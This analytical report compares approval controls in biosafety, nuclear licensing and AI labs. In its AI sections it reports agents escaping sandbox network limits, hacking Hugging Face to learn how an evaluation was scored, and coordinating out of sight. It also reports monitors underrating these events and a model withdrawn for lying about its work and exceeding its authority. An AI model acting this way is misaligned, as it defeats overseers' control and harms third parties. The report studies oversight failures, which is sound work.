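Police arrested both men on 2 June. The latest known step is an indictment on 20 August, which tdefender describes in *2 NIH Researchers Indicted for Smuggling Mpox DNA Samples into U.S*. The newsletter is an advocacy outlet and quotes mainly Munster's critics, so its account calls for some caution. The men face charges of conspiring to smuggle the samples and of making false statements to customs officers. Prosecutors allege that in December 2025, before the trip, the men discussed bringing back about 100 samples, and that they knew the samples needed approval and had to be declared. No court has convicted either man.

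Houghton's *Montana scientists, others, fear federal campaign against them* reports that a dozen scientists told her any offence seemed to be over paperwork and posed no threat to the public. She describes the arrests as part of a wider campaign by the Trump administration against federal virologists. The US attorney in Detroit presented the case as one of pathogens on a packed passenger plane. On the evidence so far, the scientists are right that the public was not in danger. Munster had helped develop the method for inactivating the virus, and the FBI's tests indicated that it had worked.

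If the allegations are true, the problem is more serious than missing paperwork. An airport officer can't see whether a virus is dead, so they depend on what the traveller declares and on documents from someone who has checked. In this case, it took an FBI laboratory to determine whether the virus was dead in 20 of the 113 vials. In the statement that Dowd quotes, NIH reminded its staff that they are responsible for complying with the rules on transporting and documenting samples. Such a rule works only if scientists tell someone what they are carrying. The customs officers, who had no part in approving the research, noticed the case because it was big.

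### Live anthrax with the right papers

A sender can declare everything in a shipment and still be wrong about what it contains. In May 2015, a Maryland company grew live anthrax bacteria from a sample it had been told was dead. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that killed anthrax spores with radiation and sent them to laboratories developing detectors and other defences. In July, the Defense Department counted 86 laboratories that had received such material from Dugway, in 20 states, Washington, D.C., and seven other countries, and the count later rose to almost 200. Nobody is known to have fallen ill.

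After the irradiation, Dugway's staff checked for surviving spores by trying to grow bacteria from a small sample of each batch. If nothing grew, they certified the batch as inactivated, and the strict rules for live anthrax no longer applied to it. The department's review found no agreed scientific standard for the radiation dose or the test. A test of a small sample could easily miss a few surviving spores in a large batch.

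Every shipment's paperwork was in order, and everyone who signed for one appears to have acted in good faith. Among the types of unsanctioned projects described earlier, this is an approval based on false or incomplete information, though nobody concealed anything. Better forms would not have helped. The error lasted for more than ten years because the recipients trusted the certificate, and it was discovered when one of them repeated the test. It makes sense for a laboratory that buys inactivated material to retest a sample of its deliveries, at least where a mistake could kill someone.

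### A forged ethics approval

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited. The project had an ethics approval in the name of a local hospital. The hospital denied that its ethics committee had ever met to discuss the project, and investigators from Guangdong province concluded in January 2019 that the approval was forged.

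The fathers had HIV, which barred the couples from fertility treatment under Chinese rules. A court in Shenzhen found that other people had taken the blood tests in their place, so the clinic's staff had false test results that agreed with the false approval form. In December 2019, the court sentenced He to three years in prison.

The hospital's ethics committee apparently never saw the application, so there is no reason to think it was lax. The weakness was that people who relied on the approval accepted the document from He Jiankui, who wanted to do the experiment. If one of them had telephoned the hospital, the forgery would probably have come out that day. Instead, a reporter for *MIT Technology Review* found the trial in a public Chinese register and published the story after the twins were born, shortly before He made his own announcement.

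A purchasing clerk who doesn't look up approval numbers would accept a made-up one, which puts the clerk in much the same position as the clinic's staff.

### Undercover purchases of radioactive material

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested for this kind of weakness at least three times. Its investigators posed as companies seeking radioactive material that could be used in a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters such material. Each test targeted the licensing system run by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the states that license on its behalf.

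The first of these tests examined whether NRC had done enough about earlier criticism of its licensing. GAO's *Nuclear Security*, testimony given to Congress in 2007, describes how investigators obtained a genuine licence for a business that existed only on paper, hardly leaving their Washington office. NRC issued the licence without establishing that the company was real. The document also did not protect NRC's limit on how much the company could buy, and the investigators altered it so that the limit no longer appeared to apply.

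After NRC tightened its procedures, GAO returned in 2015 to test the changes. It submitted three applications in the first half of that year, each from a different invented company, according to NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports that the controls held in two of the three cases. In the third, the investigators got a licence and then commitments from sellers. Each order was for a smaller, category 3 quantity. As with the toxin in the earlier example, no single order showed that the total reached category 2, which is more dangerous.

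For the third test, GAO set up five shell companies in four states from 2020 onwards, according to NRC. This time the investigators used fraudulent licences. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that two American vendors sold to them, and the full report includes photographs of the delivered material from November 2021 and March 2022. NRC learned of the operation from GAO in March 2022.

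The controls failed at different points in the two later tests. In 2015, regulators had to decide whether an applicant was genuine, and mostly got it right. The 2022 operation did not depend on their judgement, because the vendors accepted a document that no regulator had issued. Better screening of applicants, which NRC had worked on since 2007, could not have prevented that. GAO recommended that NRC immediately require vendors to verify licences for category 3 quantities with the regulator, and that it make its licences harder to forge. Six months later, NRC (2023) replied with a letter about its actions on each recommendation.

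Two vendors who sold are too few to estimate a rate for the whole trade, and GAO was rightly looking for weak points. Still, the test showed that the weakness existed and that it took an undercover buyer to find it. A company can run a modest version of this test on itself by having someone outside the laboratory submit a harmless order without a valid approval to see whether anyone stops it.

### What the known cases can show

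Most of these controls relied on information from the person they were supposed to check. The vendors accepted a licence from the buyer, and the clinic accepted a form from the researcher. Customs officers depend initially on what a traveller tells them, and CDC depends on what an importer reports. The Dugway case is similar, except that the sender was honest. In each case a second source existed or could have existed, such as the regulator's register, the hospital or an independent test. Checking invoices against approvals afterwards might also have caught some of Reedley's purchases if UMI's head had wanted to know about them. But Zhu ran the company and He Jiankui ran the project, so a control that reported only to them would have been useless. The smallpox vials are an exception, because nobody made any claim about them.

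Known cases are a biased sample because they come to light when a control fails and somebody notices, so they don't show that approval usually fails. When a committee turns down a reckless project or a supplier refuses a suspicious customer, the only trace may be a line in the minutes or a lost sale. GAO's three applications in 2015 are a rare and valuable case in which an outsider knows how many attempts were made and can count the refusals too.

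Known cases can also understate how often oversight fails, because nobody can count the failures that remain hidden. The House Select Committee on the CCP acknowledged that no one knows how many other laboratories like the one in Reedley exist in the United States, because no system monitors them. According to ABC30 headlines, authorities have since connected a laboratory in a Las Vegas home to the Reedley site, but finding a second site through the first provides little information about sites unconnected to either.

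Public institutions are probably over-represented among these cases too. NIH and the Army had to explain themselves to Congress and the press, and GAO publishes what it finds. A private company that discovers an unapproved vial in a freezer can often destroy it, correct the inventory and tell nobody, so the absence of AI companies from these cases is only weak evidence that their laboratories are better run.

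## How AI companies approve training, internal use and release

AI companies have published much more about how they approve models than about what their laboratories may buy. A developer normally makes three decisions about a frontier model: whether to start or continue training it, whether to let its own staff use it for real work, and whether to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November 2026, describes how the company handles all three. Between July and that date, OpenAI paused training twice, each time after its agents got around the limits on their internet access.

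### What the approver has to judge

OpenAI calls the three stages research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model needs a safety review to advance from one to the next. Read literally, this rule requires one review before internal use and another before release. Permission to begin training comes from a separate document, the safety case.

The approver needs different evidence at each stage because the model has access to different things. During research, OpenAI trains and tests models in sandboxes, sealed-off computing environments with no live internet connection. It does not yet rely on a model's alignment (its tendency to do what people intend), so the approver mainly has to judge whether the sandbox would contain that particular model. OpenAI tests this by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, leave the sandbox or contact agents they should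 be isolated from. If these attempts fail, that is only moderately reassuring, because the model in training may be more capable than the ones that tested the sandbox. OpenAI acknowledges this, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), and does not guarantee that a more capable model won't escape.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that once OpenAI deploys a model internally, employees can let it use the wider internet and the company's chat system, code and internal infrastructure. A sandbox that blocked all of this would make the model useless for the job. The evidence therefore has to come from the model's behaviour and from the controls around it, which should stop it from taking data out or sending sensitive information to the wrong place. OpenAI says it monitors every internal deployment in which the model uses tools.

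Internal use is probably the easiest of the three approval stages to miss, because deploying a model internally may take only a few new permissions. The model also works close to the code and systems the company uses to build its successors, and there are no customers yet to complain about it.

### Thresholds for release and for training

Releasing a model gives people outside the company access to it, and some of them will try to misuse it. OpenAI's safety framework deals mostly with this danger. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, April 2025) introduced two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented new ones. OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

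OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that has reached High capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. If a model reaches Critical capability, the safeguards must also do this during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. OpenAI may have to train a model to find out whether this second requirement applies.

On 7 August 2026, before releasing its flagship model Astra, OpenAI determined that the model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, describes the consequences. OpenAI required all work with Astra to meet the strictest security standard and kept many workloads paused until it had moved them to environments that met it. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which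 a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards and gathered evidence of alignment on a smaller scale.

OpenAI announced at the same time that it would revise the framework to cover training and deployment together. Most of the existing text dates from December 2023, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It is unclear whether the company has finished the revision. OpenAI's *Safety* page, which lists its safety publications, shows no new version between 7 October and 9 November 2026, though one may have appeared elsewhere. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 sets out how the company complies with laws such as the EU's AI Act. It covers internal use in only some cases, so the rules for approving internal use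 come mainly from the company's own practice.

### Who recommends and who decides

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different departments, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. By the test used earlier for biosafety committees, the group is advisory, because its refusal does not stop a project unless the leadership agrees.

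The board has had stronger formal powers. When OpenAI set up the advisory group in December 2023, it gave the board a veto over the leadership's decisions, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). OpenAI later turned the Safety and Security Committee into an independent board committee that can delay a release until the model meets safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. Such a power is useful if the committee hears about a decision in time. It probably will hear about a release in time, but it may learn about internal use only after employees have been working with the model for weeks, which would make its oversight a detective control rather than a preventive one.

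The post of November 2026 is vaguer than the framework. In it, OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, but does not specify who decides whether a determination goes to the group or what criteria they use.

Some leeway is sensible, just as a full biosafety committee need not vote on every cell line. But UNT Health lists the minor changes that its biosafety officer may approve alone. A comparable list for models could specify which changes in capability, access or safeguards must always go to the advisory group. Perhaps OpenAI has such a list, and "may" is just a cautious word in a public summary. If so, it could easily publish the list, because the criteria for escalating a decision would not reveal much about the models.

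### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. AI developers borrowed the method from older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. The paper counts applying a model to real-world tasks as deployment, which would include such use by the developer's own employees.

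A safety case requires more explanation than a test report. If a model fails to leave its sandbox in a thousand attempts, a test report need only include that result. In a safety case, the developer must also explain why the attempts resemble what the model might try in a real run, what would happen if one succeeded, and who would notice. A reviewer can then check each assumption separately, which is much harder if the developer only states that the model passed its tests.

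On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for using safety cases in reinforcement learning. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the safety case before a frontier run, and each should be able to veto it. The managers in charge of the run should be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this should count in their performance reviews. The company should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models, so that it can undo the effects.

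An individual veto gives a sceptical reviewer more power than a committee vote, because under these guidelines one person could stop a training run without having to win over a majority. However, all the reviewers work for the company, and some of them may want the run to go ahead. Making the responsible managers' pay and promotion depend partly on safety is a sensible way to counter this, as long as the company also rewards managers who cancel runs that would probably have been fine.

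The veto makes the guidelines look firmer than they are. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, also see limitations in how alignment researchers have used safety cases so far. The table shows how the three gates at OpenAI appear to work, including the guidelines.

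| Gate | Main evidence | Who decides | Who can veto or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Safety case, attempts to break the sandbox | Senior managers, under the September guidelines | Each of those managers |
| Internal use | Safety review of the model and the controls around it | Not clearly specified; the advisory group "may" review | Board committee oversees, no explicit veto |
| Release | Capability tests against High and Critical, evidence that safeguards work | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | Board committee can delay |

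### The pause of September 2026

OpenAI was already using safety cases when it published the guidelines, and one had just failed. That safety case, for a training run, depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet and on monitoring detecting any attempt that succeeded. On 20 September, an agent in the run found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

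According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service, and a human reviewer began to look at it three minutes later. But the run continued for about another two and a half hours. It hadn't stopped automatically as expected, and the staff were confused about whether to stop it.

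OpenAI had already announced in August that if the teams on call can't conclusively rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert, they are expected to pause the activity. If this alert had that priority, they overran the limit by about two hours. The September guidelines add an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. That would not have helped here, because somebody acknowledged the alert almost at once. The reviewer apparently did not clearly understand that it was their job to end the run.

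A later review also weakened the assumption about monitoring. OpenAI found other agents that had reached outside services by a similar route, and the monitoring system had sometimes rated these cases as less severe than they were. Some assessments treated an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for as a sign that it had not reached the internet, even though its requests had gone out.

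The company would end the pause only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and made further attempts to break the system. It added blocking controls at two independent layers, either of which should be enough to prevent the same access. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. Mediafax reports that OpenAI planned to start a new run with more alignment measures and more testing.

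Training resumed on 1 October, after an investigation and the upgrades, with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days. That is the time from the incident to the restart, so the wider pause, which the company decided on after the incident, may have been somewhat shorter. OpenAI has not publicly said who approved the restart. Under its guidelines, published two days earlier, several senior managers should have signed a new safety case, and it would be useful to know whether they did.

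OpenAI deserves some credit for keeping training paused for those days when the delay put it at a disadvantage against close competitors. But it imposed the pause, set the conditions for restarting and judged for itself that it had met them. It had also strengthened its controls after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, and Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that those upgrades proved insufficient. A restart after a second set of upgrades is therefore fairly weak evidence that the sandbox will contain the agents.

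### Control Room

On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research work. Control Room assigns each research job a number when the job starts. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must also be linked to an approved safety case, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026).

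Control Room lets the company withdraw a project's approval at any time, whereas a normal approval gate checks a project once, at the start, and then trusts people to stay within the scope. A researcher or a monitoring system can order a stop, and the job stops receiving output from the model within 35 seconds. This works without the research team's cooperation because the block is in the central software, not in the team's own code. If Control Room breaks down, the system refuses all requests. The Insider reports that this last rule already applied to frontier research in November and that OpenAI was extending it to the rest.

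In the September incident, such a system would have saved the staff from stopping the run by hand, but most of the delay came earlier. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* also notes that the 35 seconds begin only after someone or something decides to intervene. OpenAI has not released independent test results or figures on how often it has used the system and how many of the stops were false alarms.

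It makes sense to let many people stop a job but few restart it, because a needless stop delays research by some hours, while a needless restart could repeat the incident. The public descriptions explain well how jobs are stopped, but not who must approve running a terminated job again under a new number. If no one has to, a researcher who is sure the alarm was false could rerun the same experiment within minutes.

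### GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest case of a company refusing to release a model is also from September 2026. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, less than two months after its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had cancelled the release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) describes this as a rare case of a major AI company calling off a model over safety concerns. GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models in the training pause.

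Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the newspaper two reasons, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users the truth about what it had or hadn't done. It also tended to exceed its authority, continuing tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

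Both reasons concern the model's behaviour, whereas High and Critical refer to its capabilities. A model could stay below every capability threshold and still lie to its users. OpenAI seems to have refused the release on grounds that its published thresholds don't cover. That is to its credit, but it also means outsiders can't predict when the company would do so again. It is not publicly known who made the decision or whether anyone argued for releasing the model.

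Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. He may well be right, which makes the case a weaker test of the approval process. An assistant that lies about its work is a bad product as well as a risk, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to cancel it. OpenAI also still had a current model to sell, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old. The process would face a harder test if the safety staff distrusted a model that customers loved.

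After cancelling the release, OpenAI still hopes to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning and use it for later GPT-6 models. Its list of safety publications includes a document dated 26 October for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model with the same version number. It is unclear whether employees may still use GPT-6.1 Astra on the company's own systems, where a model that exceeds its authority is arguably more dangerous than in a customer's browser.

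### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

*All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, quotes Anthropic's commitment to develop an "affirmative case" once its models become capable enough. Anthropic would have to identify the most immediate risks from models that pursue misaligned goals and explain how it has reduced them to acceptable levels. This is close to a safety case, and it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. High-risk cases go to Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board's members.

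When a model reaches an alert threshold at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, corporate bodies review and approve a response plan. Their approval is a stronger check than the advice of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. However, the policy uses "such as" and "and/or" to list the possible bodies, which are the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. A manager refused by one council could therefore wonder whether another was also entitled to decide. The bodies also approve a plan for dealing with a dangerous capability, which is narrower than approving the training run that produced it.

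These were the rules in 2025, and companies often revise such policies, but their basic commitments have a lot in common. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares three companies' policies and finds that each sets conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are inadequate. All three companies also said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties, which is a weaker commitment than requiring a board's approval before work goes ahead.

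### A separate board for internal use

Company rules cover approval for internal use less than approval for training or release. In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, proposed that developers have an internal deployment team and a separate board that decides whether the company may use a model internally.

The team and the board would divide the work much as a biosafety officer and a biosafety committee do. The team would know more about the model and the systems it will work with, while the board would have less reason to hurry. This arrangement would also make clear to the company who allowed a particular internal use, which is hard to work out from OpenAI's published rules.

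It is hard to decide what counts as a new deployment. For example, a board might approve a model for writing code in a sandbox, and a month later a team might connect it to the company's chat system. The same model could then read confidential conversations and send messages to employees. If the board approves only models, it would not be told about this change, but if it had to approve every new connection, it would meet constantly. The most workable rule is probably to approve a model together with a list of what it may access, and to require an amendment for anything else. The internal deployment team could handle small amendments if the board regularly checks some of them.

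A board is also only as independent as its members, whom management would presumably appoint. OpenAI has taken a different step towards outside scrutiny. In November 2026, it signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo and METR, who will first examine models in training and internal use, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will publish their findings, but their role doesn't include the power to refuse a deployment, which a board could have.

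### The cost of waiting

The main objection to these gates is that they slow useful work, and OpenAI's experience supports it. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the security standards it introduced after July. Monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covers. OpenAI also concedes that the new requirements slow releases, which delays any good the models might do.

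Delay can harm safety, because alignment researchers need the most capable models to study how those models misbehave, and a general pause stops their experiments too. Strict approval rules may also lead developers to make models too cautious. Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that there is a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness" when it hits an obstacle.

Weak approval checks cause delays too. OpenAI's two pauses, of two weeks and 11 days, followed incidents that better controls might have prevented. A company can also limit delays by tiering its reviews, as laboratories do. OpenAI reviewed its paused workloads one by one, let some resume early under new controls, and gave priority to safety and alignment research.

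This reply is convincing for a single company but less so when several compete. A developer that waits may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. It bears any such losses alone, while everyone shares the benefit of its caution. OpenAI complained that it had put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing, without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

### Proposals for shared thresholds

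Around 1 December 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed common standards that would limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The Greek technology site Infocom reports that, under the proposal, companies would have to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross an agreed capability threshold. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if they could no longer understand what it was doing, and that society should decide how far to let such systems go.

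This would in effect give all companies a shared approval point for training. Each developer could keep its own reviewers but could no longer choose the point at which they must demand more evidence. OpenAI wants the criteria at the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow.

OpenAI favours using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and tends to improve steadily during training, so developers could use it to anticipate when a model will reach the threshold. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.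 A company could therefore make its model much more capable without officially reaching the threshold. OpenAI published its own figures to encourage a common measure, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

The proposal also does not say who would enforce the limits or what role governments might play. Without enforcement, the most cautious developers would follow the standard while others could ignore it, which is the problem the standard is meant to solve. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, but its members would judge their competitors, and a company outside the group would not have to submit anything to it.

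Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented proposals for legislation on the pace of frontier development a few hours before OpenAI's proposal came out. A law could bind companies that would never join a voluntary body, but legislators would face the same problem of measuring capability and would probably take longer to correct a badly chosen threshold. Meanwhile, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models, the first and most expensive phase of their training, by six weeks. It said the decision was independent of any safety incident.

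## How AI work proceeds without proper approval

Most of what outsiders know about AI companies bypassing their own approval rules comes from former employees and directors, court testimony, and incidents that affected others. The evidence varies in strength. xAI has admitted that someone at the company evaded a review, while the best-known stories about OpenAI's GPT-4 depend on what a few people say they saw or heard.

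### GPT-4 in India

Before GPT-4's release in March 2023, OpenAI and its investor Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before release. In 2022, Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that some colleagues believed this version contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval. According to the article, which NZ Herald reprinted, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely and did nothing to stop a wider release.

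Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, and Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied it, saying the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and that readers hoping for startling allegations would probably be disappointed, which was a fair assessment in June 2024.

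An April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation of Sam Altman, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, reports that an employee took Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, aside after a board meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, said the matter was "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, reports that Microsoft then reversed its denial and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. If Madhyamam is right, the remaining dispute is over who knew about the test and what they did.

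According to these accounts, nobody submitted the test for approval, so it belongs to the first of the four kinds of unsanctioned project. But Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI had advised against the test. If so, someone at OpenAI knew about it beforehand, and an innocent oversight at Microsoft is much less likely.

The safety board's main weakness seems to have been that Microsoft already had the model. The sender of a select agent may not ship it until the government has approved the transfer, so a recipient who skips the approval doesn't receive the agent. OpenAI could have applied the same rule by withholding each new model until the safety board agreed. Stopping the test afterwards would have been a worse remedy, because some effects of a public trial are hard to reverse. For example, thezvi argues that accounts of "Sydney", the chatbot's odd persona, ended up in the training data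 of later models.

### What OpenAI's directors heard

A second dispute concerns what Altman told his board. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey's book, he told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Director Helen Toner later learned that the safety board had approved only one.

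If Hagey's account is accurate, the directors were relying on false information, although the safety board itself may have had all the facts. Like the clinic that accepted He Jiankui's forged ethics form, the directors had no reason to ask for an approval that already appeared to exist. The account doesn't establish that Altman meant to deceive them. He could have misunderstood what the safety board had decided, which would have left the directors just as badly informed.

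Toner made a broader complaint in a May 2024 podcast, saying that Altman often gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes, so the directors could hardly tell how well these worked (Engadget, *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*). OpenAI replied that it was disappointed she kept revisiting these issues. It pointed to an independent review, which had concluded that product safety and security concerns were not why the directors fired Altman in November 2023 (Fortune, 2024).

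That reply doesn't answer her complaint, because the directors could have fired Altman for other reasons and still have received wrong information about GPT-4. The review is also hard to assess because OpenAI never released a report of it.

Other accounts support Toner in part. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarises an article in the *Atlantic*, says the directors discovered a breach of the Deployment Safety Board's protocols before they fired Altman. In testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). However, the breach may be the same Indian test, and several of these accounts probably come from the same few people, so they are weaker confirmation than the same number of independent accounts would be.

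At the same trial, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Musk's lawyer seems to have been referring to the same episode when he contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one.

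Murati's account calls for some caution because she now runs a competing company. But she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 and pressed the directors to justify firing him, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). That makes her a more credible witness than someone who had campaigned against him. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but the suit was about OpenAI's shift away from its original nonprofit form, so the verdict doesn't show whether Murati's account is accurate.

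Even if the lawyers had cleared the model, the release might have lacked proper approval. Lawyers can say whether the law requires a review, but they may not have the authority to waive a company's own safety review. The release could then belong to the fourth kind, in which someone without the authority allows the work, even if everyone had been honest. Whoever releases the model should get the decision directly from the safety board and accept a waiver only from the person named in the rules. This would help guard against both false statements and honest mistakes.

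Some of the directors' complaints are about communication rather than approval. Toner said the board found out about ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter, and another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Failing to tell directors about an important product is bad management, but it would make the launch unsanctioned only if some rule required their agreement, and none of them seems to have claimed that one did.

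### The change to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said someone had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that day. The new text instructed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI said the change was unauthorised, violated company policy and circumvented the existing review of prompt changes.

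This case is the best established because xAI admitted it, although outsiders have only the company's word for how it happened. Nobody submitted the change for review, so the case belongs to the first kind. xAI did not name the person responsible. If that person was a manager who believed they could approve the change alone, the case would be closer to the fourth kind.

xAI had a rule requiring review, but its systems let a change go live without one. It also had a recent warning. In February 2025, users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone.

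After the second incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The new checks would address the cause, but only if the software enforces them. A new benchtop DNA machine that will not run an unauthorised job is a good model for such enforcement. Publishing the prompts only helps people find a bad change once it is in use, but they don't have to rely on xAI to tell them about it.

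In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. Because xAI had published Grok's prompt, outsiders could see that the company had recently told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI apologised and blamed a code update that had been active for about 16 hours, but did not call the update unauthorised. As far as anyone can tell, people with the authority to change Grok did more damage in July than the person who evaded review in May. Better enforcement of the review alone would not have prevented this, because the reviewers would also have had to recognise the danger.

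### The evaluation that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran GPT-5.6 and a more capable, unreleased model as agents in a sandbox it believed was isolated. Some of the agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a complaint California later filed.

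METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that OpenAI had not approved. The agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the researchers hid the evaluation or ran it without permission, though it is unclear who approved it. Whoever did relied on at least two assumptions, that the agents could not reach the internet and that they could not communicate with each other, and both turned out to be false. It is also unclear whether anyone had tested these assumptions beforehand with models of similar ability.

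OpenAI could have caught the mistake early by watching the agents closely. But it later admitted that it had not monitored them in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). This is the most damaging fact about the approval because people inside the company already recognised the need for monitoring, whereas nobody can be expected to foresee a particular unknown software flaw.

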